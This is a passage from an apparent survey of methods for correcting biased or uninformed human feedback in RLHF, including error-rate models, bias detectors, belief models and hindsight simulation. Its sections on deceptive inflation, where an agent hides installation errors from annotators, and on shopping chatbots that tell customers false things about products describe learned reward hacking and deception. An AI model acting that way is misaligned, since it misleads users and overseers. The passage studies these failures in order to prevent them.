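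A language model that plays an annotator who prefers the correct answer will probably choose that answer every time. The chances of that choice under the two possible preferences are then 100% and 0%, so Bayes' rule gives back the annotator's vote uncorrected. To be useful, the prompt has to separate what the person wants from how well they judge. For example, it might describe someone who wants accurate medical advice but has no medical training and spends one minute on each pair of answers. The model also has to ignore anything it knows that this person doesn't.

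### Estimating the error rates from the votes

A developer can also run the inversion without a language model, by learning the error rates from annotators who judged the same pairs. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method from the 1970s. The method estimates a table of nine probabilities for each annotator. For each possible true preference (the first answer, the second answer or a tie), the table gives the chance that the annotator votes for each of those three options. The method uses the current tables and Bayes' rule to estimate the true preference for each pair, updates the tables from those estimates, and repeats until the tables settle.

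The system drops pairs whose estimated preference is a tie and gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. The weight is ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where s runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for full agreement and λ is a constant. An even split still gets a weight of ½, and the weight rises towards 1 as s/λ grows. Huang and colleagues report that models trained this way outperformed those trained with standard methods.

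This approach suits annotators who are careless or habitually vote for a tie, but it works poorly for a bias that everyone shares. The tables record whether an annotator favours the first or second answer, so they don't capture a preference for confident answers, which may appear in either position. The method also estimates each annotator's reliability from their agreement with others. If most annotators are swayed by a confident tone, the few who aren't will disagree with the rest and probably get low reliability scores.

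A developer who can name the bias can correct it better. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) adds one number per annotator to the choice formula, a bonus for answers with a stated attribute such as length. It extends Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the votes without a separate reward model. During training, BA-DPO gives less weight to votes that match the annotator's estimated bias and more to votes that go against it.

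Ferrara and colleagues proved that the votes are enough to determine how much more biased one annotator is than another, provided that shared comparisons link the two directly or through other annotators. But the average bias, which is the shared bias the method is meant to remove, can't be determined from the votes because of the ambiguity behind the 62% in the worked example.

Ferrara and colleagues correct the bias with a standard from outside the votes. By default, training starts from the existing language model with every bonus at zero. In their experiments, the bonuses then absorbed the annotators' shared bias, so the model kept using the attribute about as often as before. Alternatively, the developer can set a target rate for the attribute. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice normative, and for some attributes it is easy. In one experiment, they added signatures to answers, with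 first names that signal gender and race, and simulated 60 annotators who favoured certain names. The model initially used favoured and other names equally often. Ordinary DPO raised its probability of choosing a favoured name to 0.96, and the corrected method removed 81 to 95% of that shift.

Ferrara and colleagues also tested the method on 30,847 judgements by 227 real annotators. It removed about half of the extra length that DPO had added, with no loss of judged quality. Length is a harder case than names because some people want longer answers. The method corrects only the attributes on the developer's list. When they declared just one of the two attributes in the signatures, the model kept its bias on the other and part of its bias on the declared one.

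### Giving suspect votes less weight

A bias detector could catch errors that are hard to express as an attribute, such as a failure of logic. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate D_f, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced a given vote. Each vote then gets its own rationality parameter:

β_new = logistic(k(θ − D_f))

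The threshold θ is the value of D_f at which β falls to 0.5, and k sets how steeply β falls. On the larger of their two datasets, Horter and colleagues used θ = 0.40 and k = 30. With these settings, β is 0.82 when D_f is 0.35, 0.18 when it is 0.45 and 0.05 when it is 0.50, so most of the drop happens within 0.05 of the threshold.

Both datasets consist of questions designed to provoke a bias. A well-known question of this kind describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers. The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases. The larger, CogBias, has about 29,000 on 29 biases, after Horter and colleagues removed those about stereotypes.

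Horter and colleagues reduced each question to one correct and one biased answer. For BRU, the correct answers came from an answer key, and a language model picked the option that best fitted the bias. For CogBias, they treated the least biased option, by the dataset's own measure, as correct and the most biased option as the biased answer. They used no human annotators and wrote the votes themselves, normally three for the biased answer and one for the correct answer on every question.

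Horter and colleagues also used two detectors. For BRU, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking gave the biased answer the higher score in 98% of pairs. For CogBias, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, compared the two answers in both orders and picked the more biased one. It tended to pick the wrong answer on some biases, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples per bias to decide whether to reverse its scores. After this calibration, it was right on 82.2% of pairs.

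Calibrating on cases in which the right answer is known, as Shah and colleagues suggested, deals with the sign-flip problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. It requires only a few hundred labels, but it also requires knowing which bias each comparison might involve, and nobody has sorted ordinary preference data that way. This may matter less with current models, since the stronger detector needed no calibration.

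Horter and colleagues trained a reward model on the weighted votes and then trained a language model against it. They measured how often that model picked the correct answer on new questions:

| Votes per CogBias question | β fixed at 1 | β set by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 1 biased | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 correct, 3 biased | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 correct, 5 biased | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model scored 42.4%. When biased votes outnumbered the others three to one, ordinary training left the model giving almost no correct answers, while corrected training raised its score 25 points above the original. A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0%. Performance on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, did not change significantly.

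The corrected model scored 49.2% on BRU, compared with about 10% with a fixed β. The test set had only 21 questions, and the model's 8.3-point lead over the untrained model was not statistically significant. However, the model trained on BRU also improved on anchoring questions from CogBias, answering 44.3% correctly compared with 37.7% before training, which suggests it learned something more general than the answers to particular questions.

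### How a minority of votes can win

The relative strength of the training updates explains both the collapse and the recovery. Each vote raises the reward of the chosen answer relative to the other. At the start, when the two rewards are equal, the strength of this push is proportional to β. Three biased votes push one way with a combined strength proportional to 3β_biased, and one correct vote pushes the other way with a strength proportional to β_correct. The correct answer's relative reward therefore rises only if β_biased is less than a third of β_correct, or less than a fifth if there are five biased votes for each correct one.

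This is easy to achieve because the formula is steep. If D_f is 0.35 for the correct vote, it only has to exceed 0.43 for the biased votes. For a pair considered on its own, the training loss has a single minimum, so the reward gap also ends up on the side it first moves toward.

A fixed β cannot have this effect, since it strengthens or weakens both sides equally. Besides β = 1, Horter and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, as well as random values unrelated to the answer chosen. All of these models did about equally badly. The comparison confirms that the improvement came from the detector's scores, but there was no reason to expect the alternatives to work.

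Down-weighting can therefore let a minority outvote a biased majority, but it can never reverse a vote. A β of zero removes a vote's influence, and any positive β leaves it favoring the same option. In this experiment, every question had a correct vote that could decide the result once the biased votes were down-weighted. Most preference datasets have only one vote per pair. If that vote is wrong and the detector catches it, the reward model learns nothing from the pair and has to infer the right order from other pairs.

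The detector's β also differs from a usual annotator model because it depends on which answer the person chose, so the chances of the two possible choices need not add up to 100%. Suppose B leads by one unit, and β is 1 for votes for B and 0.05 for votes for A. The formula then gives a 73% chance of choosing B and a 49% chance of choosing A. The numbers make sense as degrees of trust in a vote, but a developer could not use them to predict how people will choose.

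They also don't measure how large a bias is, which can lead to overcorrection. In the worked example, 62% of annotators choose A, but B is actually better by one unit. If each vote for A counts as 0.22 of a vote, the reward model recovers that gap. If it counts as 0.01, the reward model still ranks B higher but puts the gap at 4.1 units.

In a different pair, the confident answer really is better by one unit. Annotators choose it 92% of the time, partly for its quality and partly for its tone. It stays ahead by one unit at a weight of 0.22, but at 0.01 the hedging answer wins by 2.1. With the CogBias settings, β drops to 0.01 at a D_f of only 0.55. A detector that reacted to tone would therefore train the model to avoid confident answers even when they are correct. This could not happen in the CogBias and BRU data, because the biased answer was always wrong.

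### Did the votes contribute anything?

Horter and colleagues never tried the simpler method of relabeling the data with the detector, which already picked out the more biased answer in each pair. On CogBias, the detector ranked 82.2% of validation pairs correctly, and the model trained with its help answered 67.6% of test questions correctly. On BRU, the figures were 98.0% and 49.2%. The validation and test figures come from different questions, and a model trained on the detector's labels would not necessarily match the detector's accuracy. Still, training on those labels might work better than the method they tested.

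In their main experiment, Horter and colleagues constructed the votes so that every question split three to one in favour of the wrong answer. These votes could not help a developer tell easy questions from hard ones, or careful annotators from careless ones. All the useful information about which answer was right came from the detector. The results show that the method can pass a detector's judgement on to a language model through heavily biased data. They do not show whether it can combine that judgement with what real annotators know, which is the reason for keeping human votes at all.

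The results for individual biases fit this reading. The detector was more than 85% accurate on 21 of the 29 biases, and on each of these the corrected model beat the one with a fixed β by more than 80 points. On the four biases where the detector was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues note that a poor detector did no further harm, but the model with a fixed β was already wrong about 98% of the time, so it could hardly have done worse. If every bias had an equal share of the test, the corrected model averaged at most 35% on the eight biases outside the group of 21. The untrained model averaged 42.4% over all the questions, so the corrected training may have made the model worse on some biases than it was before training.

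Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the detector's scores. Even when this lowered the detector's accuracy to 57%, β still separated correct from biased votes slightly more strongly when the detector was right than when it was wrong. They calculated this from the scores without training new models. A detector that shares the annotators' bias is a greater danger than random noise, because it would approve a whole class of mistaken votes and flag the annotators who voted correctly.

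### Judging the pair or judging the vote

Some researchers adjust β according to how hard the comparison is, regardless of which answer the annotator chose. In the 2024 workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan modify the choice formula to reflect how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match their real preferences, given their knowledge and judgement. Where annotators were likely to be unreliable, their models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained by existing methods.

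Horter and colleagues object that this approach treats a good answer to a tricky question as no more trustworthy than a bad one. Someone with statistical training who gets the Linda problem right, for example, gives unusually valuable feedback. They tested this on BRU by giving both answers to a question the same bias score. Accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β. It was 54.6% when the scores depended only on the chosen answer, and 50.2% when they combined both kinds of information.

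Giving both answers the same score could not work in this test because it doesn't change a three-to-one majority. It is more useful for datasets that mix hard and easy comparisons. Suppose annotators reward length when they can't check the facts and accuracy when they can. If the votes on checkable pairs count for more, the reward model will learn to reward accuracy and may do so on the other pairs too. BRU had no easy questions with mostly correct votes for the reward model to learn from.

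Lowering β for a whole pair can also make the error worse when many people have voted on it. A low β means that people choose almost at random, so only a large difference in quality could explain a clear majority. This is why A's false lead in the worked example grew as β fell. A developer who wants a doubtful pair to matter less should multiply its contribution to the loss by a small number and leave β unchanged.

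### Deleting or reversing the vote

A language model can replace an annotator's biased score with its own. In *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Nazir and Banerjee (2025) tried this in a driving simulator. They simulated the human annotator with a set of rules, which they altered to reward aggressive or reckless driving. At each step, a language model received a description of the situation and the annotator's score. It either accepted the score or labelled it biased and replaced it. In one case it changed a score of 4.0 to −1.5 because the car had crashed.

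Training directly on the aggressive scores cut the car's average reward from 28.5 to 5.9, and correcting the scores brought it back to 28.5. But the language model's own scores, with no human input, also gave 28.5. In a second task with a robot arm, the corrected scores led to an average reward of −12.2 and the language model's own scores to −11.6, where higher is better. Keeping the human scores in the correction didn't help in either task. The human rules meant to be unbiased led to −38.2 in the robot-arm task, worse than the reckless rules at −30.0, so that task is weak evidence about bias. The best result in the driving task, 29.4, came from fitting a reward model to the uncorrected aggressive scores.

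For text, researchers have compared deleting suspect votes with reversing them. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four public datasets, some of which have labels from AI systems. One method asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to score both answers, and flagged the label if the rejected answer scored higher. Another used a committee of six public reward models and flagged the label if more than half of them disagreed with it. Yeh and Li then trained the same language model on each version of the data and had a separate reward model score its answers:

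| Treatment of the data | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o flags, pair deleted | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o flags, label reversed | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Committee flags, pair deleted | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee flags, label reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Deleting the pairs that the committee flagged gave the best score on every dataset. Reversing their labels scored worse than deleting them in all eight comparisons, and worse than leaving the data unchanged in seven.

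*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, helps explain why. They examined a sample of the Anthropic-HH data by hand and identified six sources of unreliable labels. Only one was plain mistakes, such as choosing an answer about board games when the user had asked for date ideas other than board games. In other cases, people applied different standards, the question was a matter of taste, or both answers were harmful or wrong. Reversing a label corrects a plain mistake. If both answers explain how to cheat in an exam, though, reversing the label only teaches the model to prefer the other explanation.

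Yeh and Li found something similar when they inspected 50 of the pairs the committee had flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Some of the flagged labels were correct. Much of the benefit of deletion may therefore come from removing poor prompts, which has little to do with bias. Yeh and Li had no list of the wrong labels, so they could not measure how many errors each method caught. Their scores also come from a reward model, which may favour the same responses as a committee of reward models, although human judgements agreed well with GPT-4o's in a small check.

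Reversing labels sometimes improves results. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset and then reversing the labels that differed from its predictions, which were 25% of the labels in the Anthropic-HH data and 20% in a set of summaries. Training on the altered labels raised scores from 51.0 to 55.7 on the first dataset and from 59.4 to 60.2 on the second. Yeh and Li tried a similar procedure on Anthropic-HH, using the average of eight reward models, and their score fell from 6.00 to 5.25. The two studies measured success differently, which may explain some of the conflict.

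This procedure is dangerous when annotators share a bias, whatever its average effect. A reward model trained on the votes in the worked example will score A above B, contradicting the 38% of annotators who correctly chose B. Deleting or reversing their votes leaves a unanimous vote for A. A committee of outside reward models protects against the quirks of one dataset, but those models were also trained on human preferences. Shapira and colleagues found that such models often favour agreement with a user's false belief, so a committee of them could flag the annotators who rejected flattering answers.

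## Can a language model fill in what the annotator did not know?

An annotator can be careful and unbiased and still be wrong about what the AI did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early case from OpenAI in which people judged videos of an AI trying to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the annotators thought it was holding the ball and approved, which rewarded the wrong behaviour.

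The annotators wanted the hand to grasp the ball, and they approved when they thought it had. The training method then mistakenly credited their approval to what the hand had actually done. Lang and Forré propose crediting it to what the annotators believed had happened. If a developer knows that annotators thought they saw a grasp, their approval is good evidence that they value grasping, and the developer can reward real grasps. A bias detector could at best have given these votes less weight, which would discard that evidence.

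### Working back from a false belief

Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, the general properties that an annotator cares about. Each feature has a reward r, which is positive if the annotator likes the feature and negative if they dislike it. A list of numbers called λ records how much of each feature is really present in a piece of behaviour. A second list, ε, records how much of each the annotator believes is present. The annotator's rating and the true value then use the same rewards with different lists:

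rating = ε₁r₁ + ε₂r₂ + …

true value = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + …

The lists can differ because the annotator saw only part of what happened, or because the annotator saw everything but couldn't judge it, as with a mathematical proof that is too hard to check. The theory assumes that the developer knows the features, the two lists, and the ratings. Only the rewards, which represent the annotator's latent preference, are unknown.

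Suppose an annotator cares about two things in a video clip: whether the hand grasps the ball and whether it scratches the table. A grasp is worth 4 to them and a scratch −3, but the developer doesn't know this. The annotator rates two clips, and in the table each pair of numbers gives the grasp and then the scratch:

| Clip | What happened (λ) | What the annotator believed (ε) | Rating | True value |
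|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The hand stops in front of the ball | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| 2. The hand grasps the ball and scratches the table | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

From clip 1, the developer learns that the annotator gives 4 for a grasp they believe happened. The annotator rated clip 2 lower by 3 and believed the scratch was the only difference, so a scratch must be worth −3. Applied to what really happened, these rewards give 0 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, which reverses the incorrect order of the ratings. The developer can also infer that a grasp without a scratch, which neither clip shows, would be worth 4.

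This worked even though the annotator was wrong about clip 1, because the annotator's beliefs must vary but needn't be accurate. The developer can recover the true values if the believed lists span the real ones, meaning that the real list for any possible behaviour is a weighted sum of believed lists. Here, any real list (a, b) = (a − b)(1, 0) + b(1, 1), so its true value is (a − b) times the first rating plus b times the second. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ratings determine all the true values.

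Now suppose the camera never shows the table, so the annotator never notices a scratch. Both clips get a rating of 4. The developer can still work out that a grasp is worth 4, but the ratings would be the same whether a scratch was worth −3, 0 or 10. If the developer's method settled on 10, it would train the hand to scratch the table. More clips from the same camera wouldn't help, but a single clip from another angle would if the annotator noticed a scratch in it. The developer could then work out that a scratch is worth −3 and lower the value of clip 2 from 4 to 1, even though the annotator never saw the scratch in that clip.

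Lang and Forré illustrate the same failure with an evaluator who overlooks a security flaw in a piece of code. Rewards that favour such flaws then fit the evaluator's feedback as well as the correct rewards do. Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator spots a flaw solves the problem. Outside knowledge can sometimes replace extra feedback. In another example, a developer wants to write stories for a child who cares about four features, including scariness and moral lessons. Four suitable ratings are enough to recover all four rewards. If the developer already knows that a child's taste for scariness is always the exact opposite of their taste for moral lessons, three ratings are enough.

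A developer who is wrong about the annotator's beliefs can draw the wrong lesson from honest feedback. Suppose the developer doesn't realise that the scratch in clip 2 was out of view. The developer assumes the annotator saw the scratch and still gave the clip a 4, and so concludes that scratches don't matter. The ratings fit this conclusion perfectly, so the developer can't detect the mistake from them.

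The method's guarantee is also weaker when annotators compare outputs, as they usually do in RLHF, because a comparison reveals only the difference between two ratings. In the first version of the example, the difference of 3 shows how much a scratch lowers the rating. It doesn't show how much a grasp raises it, since the annotator thought both clips showed one. To learn that, the developer would need another clip in which the hand clearly misses the ball.

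### An earlier version with hidden error messages

The idea goes back to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which studies annotators who see only part of what an AI does. In one example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer, and the annotator reads a log of the results. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the annotator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. An annotator who considers hiding unlikely will rate a log with a hidden failure above one with a visible error message, and RLHF then teaches the agent to hide its failures.

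Suspicious annotators cause the opposite problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log. If the annotator tends to assume the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to print long reports that the annotator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call the first pattern deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They proved that, if what happened fully determines what the annotator sees, at least one of the two must occur whenever RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is.

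Lang and colleagues then gave the training method the exact beliefs of a simulated annotator in four versions of the two examples. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behaviour in all four, and the corrected method chose the best behaviour in three. It failed in the fourth, where a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had used the hiding command, so the feedback couldn't show how much the annotator minded the command. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback had the same gap there. They also constructed a case in which some of the values that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does, so knowing the annotator's beliefs is not always enough to make the correction safe.

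They proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, as long as knowing the beliefs exactly would be enough to determine the values completely. Lang and Forré have not yet extended this result to their own theory.

The two theories define belief differently. In the 2024 paper, a belief gives a probability to every possible sequence of events, including each step the agent might have taken out of sight. Nobody thinks this way, and a developer could never write down such a belief for a complicated task. Lang and colleagues themselves suggested using features of the situation that matter to the annotator, and Lang and Forré later did so.

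### Replacing the annotator's features with others

Developers don't have a list of the features that annotators use, or a record of what annotators believed about each one. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different belief model could stand in for the true one. They say that a substitute covers the true model if, for any rewards the annotator might have, some set of rewards in the substitute gives the same true value to every behaviour and the same rating to everything the annotator is shown. If the substitute is also complete, any rewards that reproduce the ratings also give the true values, so the developer doesn't need to find out which features the annotator was using.

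For example, an annotator may think of damage to the table as one thing, while the substitute counts scratches and dents separately. Giving scratches and dents the same reward reproduces every judgement the annotator could make, so the substitute covers the true model. But the extra detail can make the substitute incomplete, even when the annotator's own model is complete. If annotators have only ever noticed scratches and dents together, their ratings determine the combined reward but not the reward for a scratch alone.

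The developer can solve this by assuming that scratches and dents have equal rewards. Lang and Forré do something similar with a robot hand that presses a button on a grid of four squares and an evaluator who sees the scene only from below. The feedback left some values undetermined when the substitute allowed mirror-image positions to have different rewards, but determined all of them when it required those rewards to be equal.

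Covering is a weak requirement in one respect, because a model with a single feature, "goodness", always covers the truth if its lists record how good each behaviour is and how good the annotator thinks it is. But to fill in those lists, the developer would already have to know how good each behaviour is. Lang and Forré point this out, and add that a belief model is useful only if it is easier to obtain than the values it is meant to reveal.

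### Reading beliefs from a language model

Lang and Forré suggest that a language model could supply both lists. As it processes a text, a language model produces long lists of internal numbers called representations. Earlier research has found that many human concepts correspond to simple weighted sums of these numbers. The representations might therefore serve as a substitute set of features. The procedure would have four steps:

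1. A capable model reads the full record of what the AI did, and its representation serves as λ.
2. A version of the model that imitates the annotator reads what the annotator saw, and its representation serves as ε.
3. The developer finds a weight for each number in ε so that the weighted sum predicts the annotator's rating.
4. The developer applies the same weights to λ to estimate the true value.

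In the robot-hand case, the imitation of the annotator should represent clip 1 as a grasp, so the weights would come to reward grasping. The capable model would represent the same clip as a miss, so the clip would get no reward.

For this to work, the capable model must know the truth about anything the annotator cares about, which could include whether a difficult mathematical claim is true. Lang and Forré assume the model is capable enough, because they aim to supervise powerful future systems.

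The imitation in step 2 is harder, and Lang and Forré call it the most speculative part of their proposal. Imitation is easiest when the annotator is limited only by what they could see, so that a smarter observer with the same view would learn no more. The developer can then use the same model for both lists and give it only the annotator's view in step 2. This is ordinary RLHF except that the reward model is given only the annotator's view while it learns from the ratings, and the full record when it scores new behaviour.

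When annotators misunderstand what they can see, the model has to reproduce their misunderstanding. Lang and Forré suggest three ways to do this. The developer could put an instruction before the input, telling the model to think about it "like a typical human evaluator". They could fine-tune the model (train it further) to imitate evaluators. Or they could use an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved before training was complete, in the hope that it has the same blind spots as a person.

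Lang and Forré doubt that instructions or fine-tuning would change the representations in the right way. A language model can write as another person would, but its representations may still reflect what it would otherwise conclude. Researchers in earlier studies could sometimes predict from a model's representations whether a statement was true, even when the model's answer was false. If the same happens here, a model playing the annotator could write that the hand is holding the ball while still representing a miss. The two lists would then match, and the weights would credit the praise to the miss, as ordinary training does. As counterevidence, Lang and Forré cite a model trained on psychology experiments whose representations helped to predict people's brain activity.

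Using an earlier checkpoint avoids role-play because the checkpoint has less knowledge, but the gaps in its knowledge may differ from a person's. It might miss a joke that any annotator would get and spot a coding error that most would overlook. The weights learned in step 3 also have to keep their meaning when the developer moves them to the finished model, whose representations may be organised differently.

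Lang and Forré did not test any part of the proposal, but they suggested experiments. One would use simulated evaluators with known features and beliefs, in environments small enough to calculate in advance what the feedback can reveal. Another would use sparse autoencoders, tools that translate a model's representations into features people can interpret. A researcher could train one on the capable model, apply it to the imitation of the annotator, and see which features it finds. If "the hand is holding the ball" appeared for clip 1, the imitation would extend to the representations as well as the text.

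### Judging after the outcome

Annotators can also lack information about the future. Someone who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a conversation doesn't yet know whether the product will suit them, and their expectations come partly from the chatbot. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on such ratings rewards chatbots for raising false hopes. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution and the shop had none, but the chatbot trained on ratings given straight after the conversation said that two of the three televisions had it.

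True utility measures how well a customer did. A purchase that lacks the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, with a maximum of 1. A customer who hears the truth buys nothing and scores 0. A customer who believes the false claim expects a score of up to 1 and so gives a high rating, but actually scores −1.

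Liang and colleagues use "foresight value" to mean the value that a customer expects after the conversation. Their alternative is the hindsight value, which comes from a world model, here a language model that predicts what happens next. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a customer talks to a chatbot and decides what to buy. The world model then simulates the result, such as whether the television has 8K resolution. A judge decides which of two conversations was better only after the simulation, and training uses that choice in the normal way.

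The world model doesn't need the conversation as input, so the chatbot can't improve the predicted outcome of a purchase by describing the product more favourably, even if the prediction is inaccurate. This is the central argument for the method, and it holds even when the chatbot's underlying model makes the predictions.

However, a chatbot can still influence which product the customer buys. Suppose the world model values one laptop at 0.9 when its true value is 0.3, and correctly values another at 0.7. Training will reward the chatbot for selling the first laptop, possibly without lying. Hiding the conversation from the world model prevents the chatbot from causing prediction errors, but not from exploiting existing ones.

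Liang and colleagues also proved a theorem about how far ahead the judge needs to see. It assumes that the judge is Boltzmann-rational, that the reward at each step lies within fixed limits, and that each step counts for less than the one before by a discount factor γ. If the judge sees N steps of the outcome, the probability of choosing the first of two histories lies within this range:

logistic(β(difference in true value ± γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)))

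The term after the ± sign is the most that the unseen future could change the comparison. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this term is 9 when the judge sees no outcomes, about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. If the true difference is one unit, even 20 steps may not be enough to put the better history ahead. If the judge sees enough steps, its choices become arbitrarily close to those of someone who sees everything.

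The formula supports showing judges more of what really happens, but it has no term for errors in the simulated outcomes, so it doesn't establish how good a simulation has to be. It also still assumes that the judge is Boltzmann-rational, so it doesn't correct for a bias that remains once the judge knows the outcome.

### Results with simulated and real customers

Liang and colleagues tested the method in simulated shops, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each task, the chatbot could see a table with the price and eight features of three options, and the customer had to ask about the features. All the training feedback came from Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, which played the customer, predicted the outcomes and judged the conversations. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 of its choices for training and 1,000 for validation.

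They used these choices to train two much smaller Llama models as chatbots. Part of the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task appear below. One set of models used DPO, and the other used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that relies on a separate reward model. Ratings run from −1 to 1:

| Training | When the judge chose | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
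| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A customer who bought nothing would score 0, so the chatbots trained on immediate feedback did more harm than good, even though their ratings were almost perfect. Training on simulated outcomes made the chatbots useful, but their score of 0.18 was still far below the maximum of 1. A weaker world model still gave most of the benefit (last row). In the other two tasks, training on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while training on hindsight feedback raised true utility substantially.

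Some of the effect carried over to questions unrelated to shopping. On HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise invented information, Llama-3-8B answered 57% of the question-answering items correctly before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback in the shopping task, and 58% after training with hindsight.

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants in the United States for ten shopping scenarios to test whether the chatbots also helped real people. Half used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained with hindsight. Participants had a requirement to meet, chose questions from a short menu and read answers that the chatbot had generated in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and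 buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost identical first ratings, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better one. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first ratings had no significant correlation with how well customers did. This is good evidence from real people that feedback given before the outcome can be badly misleading, and that training on simulated outcomes can reduce the problem.

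The study tested the finished chatbots and did not use participants' judgements to train them. The method lets either people or a language model judge the simulated outcomes, but the experiments do not show how well it works when people do the judging. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten training scenarios, and Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the majority every time. It also matched 95% of people's decisions about what to buy. Ten scenarios are a small sample, since a judge that agreed with the majority 75% of the time would still have a 6% chance of matching all ten.

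Information the judge lacks can still distort the training. In the main version of RLHS, the simulated outcome covers only the product that the customer bought. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models were known to have them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only suitable option, so the customer bought it. The outcome showed that it had adjustable racks, but not that a cheaper model had them too. This purchase scores 0.81 under the researchers' formula, much better than an unsuitable one, even though the chatbot misled the customer. Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots with a judge who had the full information, which brought ratings into line with true utility.

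### Simulating a mistake or simulating the facts

A belief model and a simulated outcome both deal with missing information, but they ask a language model for very different things:

| | Belief model | Simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| What the language model supplies | What the annotator wrongly believed | What the annotator didn't know |
| What it has to get right | The annotator's mistake | The facts |
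| Which feedback it improves | Feedback already collected | New feedback, given after the outcome |
| Who could check it | Someone who asks annotators what they believed | Someone who waits for the real outcome |

Better language models should simulate outcomes more accurately, and Liang and colleagues expect this to improve their method. The same progress may make beliefs harder to simulate, because a model that notices every scratch has to work out which ones a person would miss and leave them out of its representation of the scene. Lang and Forré need a model that knows more than the annotator for one of their lists, and one limited to the annotator's knowledge for the other.

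Errors in the two methods also have different effects. If a simulated outcome is wrong, the annotator judges a situation that would never have happened, but comparing the prediction with real outcomes can reveal the error. If a simulated belief is wrong, the developer misreads what the annotator wants, as with the scratch that was out of view. Asking annotators what they believed would expose some of these errors. It would work less well for things they never thought about, because the question itself might bring those things to mind.

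Neither method can correct every kind of mistake. People who get the Linda problem wrong already have all the facts they need, so showing them an outcome gives them no missing information. The theory of belief models could in principle treat their error as a false belief about which statement is more probable. But the language model would then have to reproduce the fallacy, which is harder than leaving out something that was off camera.

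The shopping experiments were also a favourable test for simulated outcomes. Whether a purchase was good depended only on the customer's requirement and a table of prices and features, so a short formula could have replaced the judge. Many outputs that annotators compare have less clear-cut outcomes. To simulate what happens after someone sends a condolence letter, the world model has to predict how a grieving reader will react. Even in the shopping experiments, the outcome depended partly on what the simulated customer decided to buy after hearing the chatbot's advice. When the missing facts are about people, the simulation again depends on how closely a language model can imitate a person.

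## How closely do simulated annotators match real ones?

A language model can imitate annotators at three levels. It can pick the answer most of them pick, reproduce the spread of opinion among them, or predict what a specific annotator will choose.

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. In the worked example, 62% of annotators choose the confident answer A. A simulator that always picks A agrees with the majority but misses the 38% who choose B. A simulator that picks A at random 62% of the time reproduces this split, but it matches an individual annotator's choice only 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²), compared with 62% for the simulator that always picks A.

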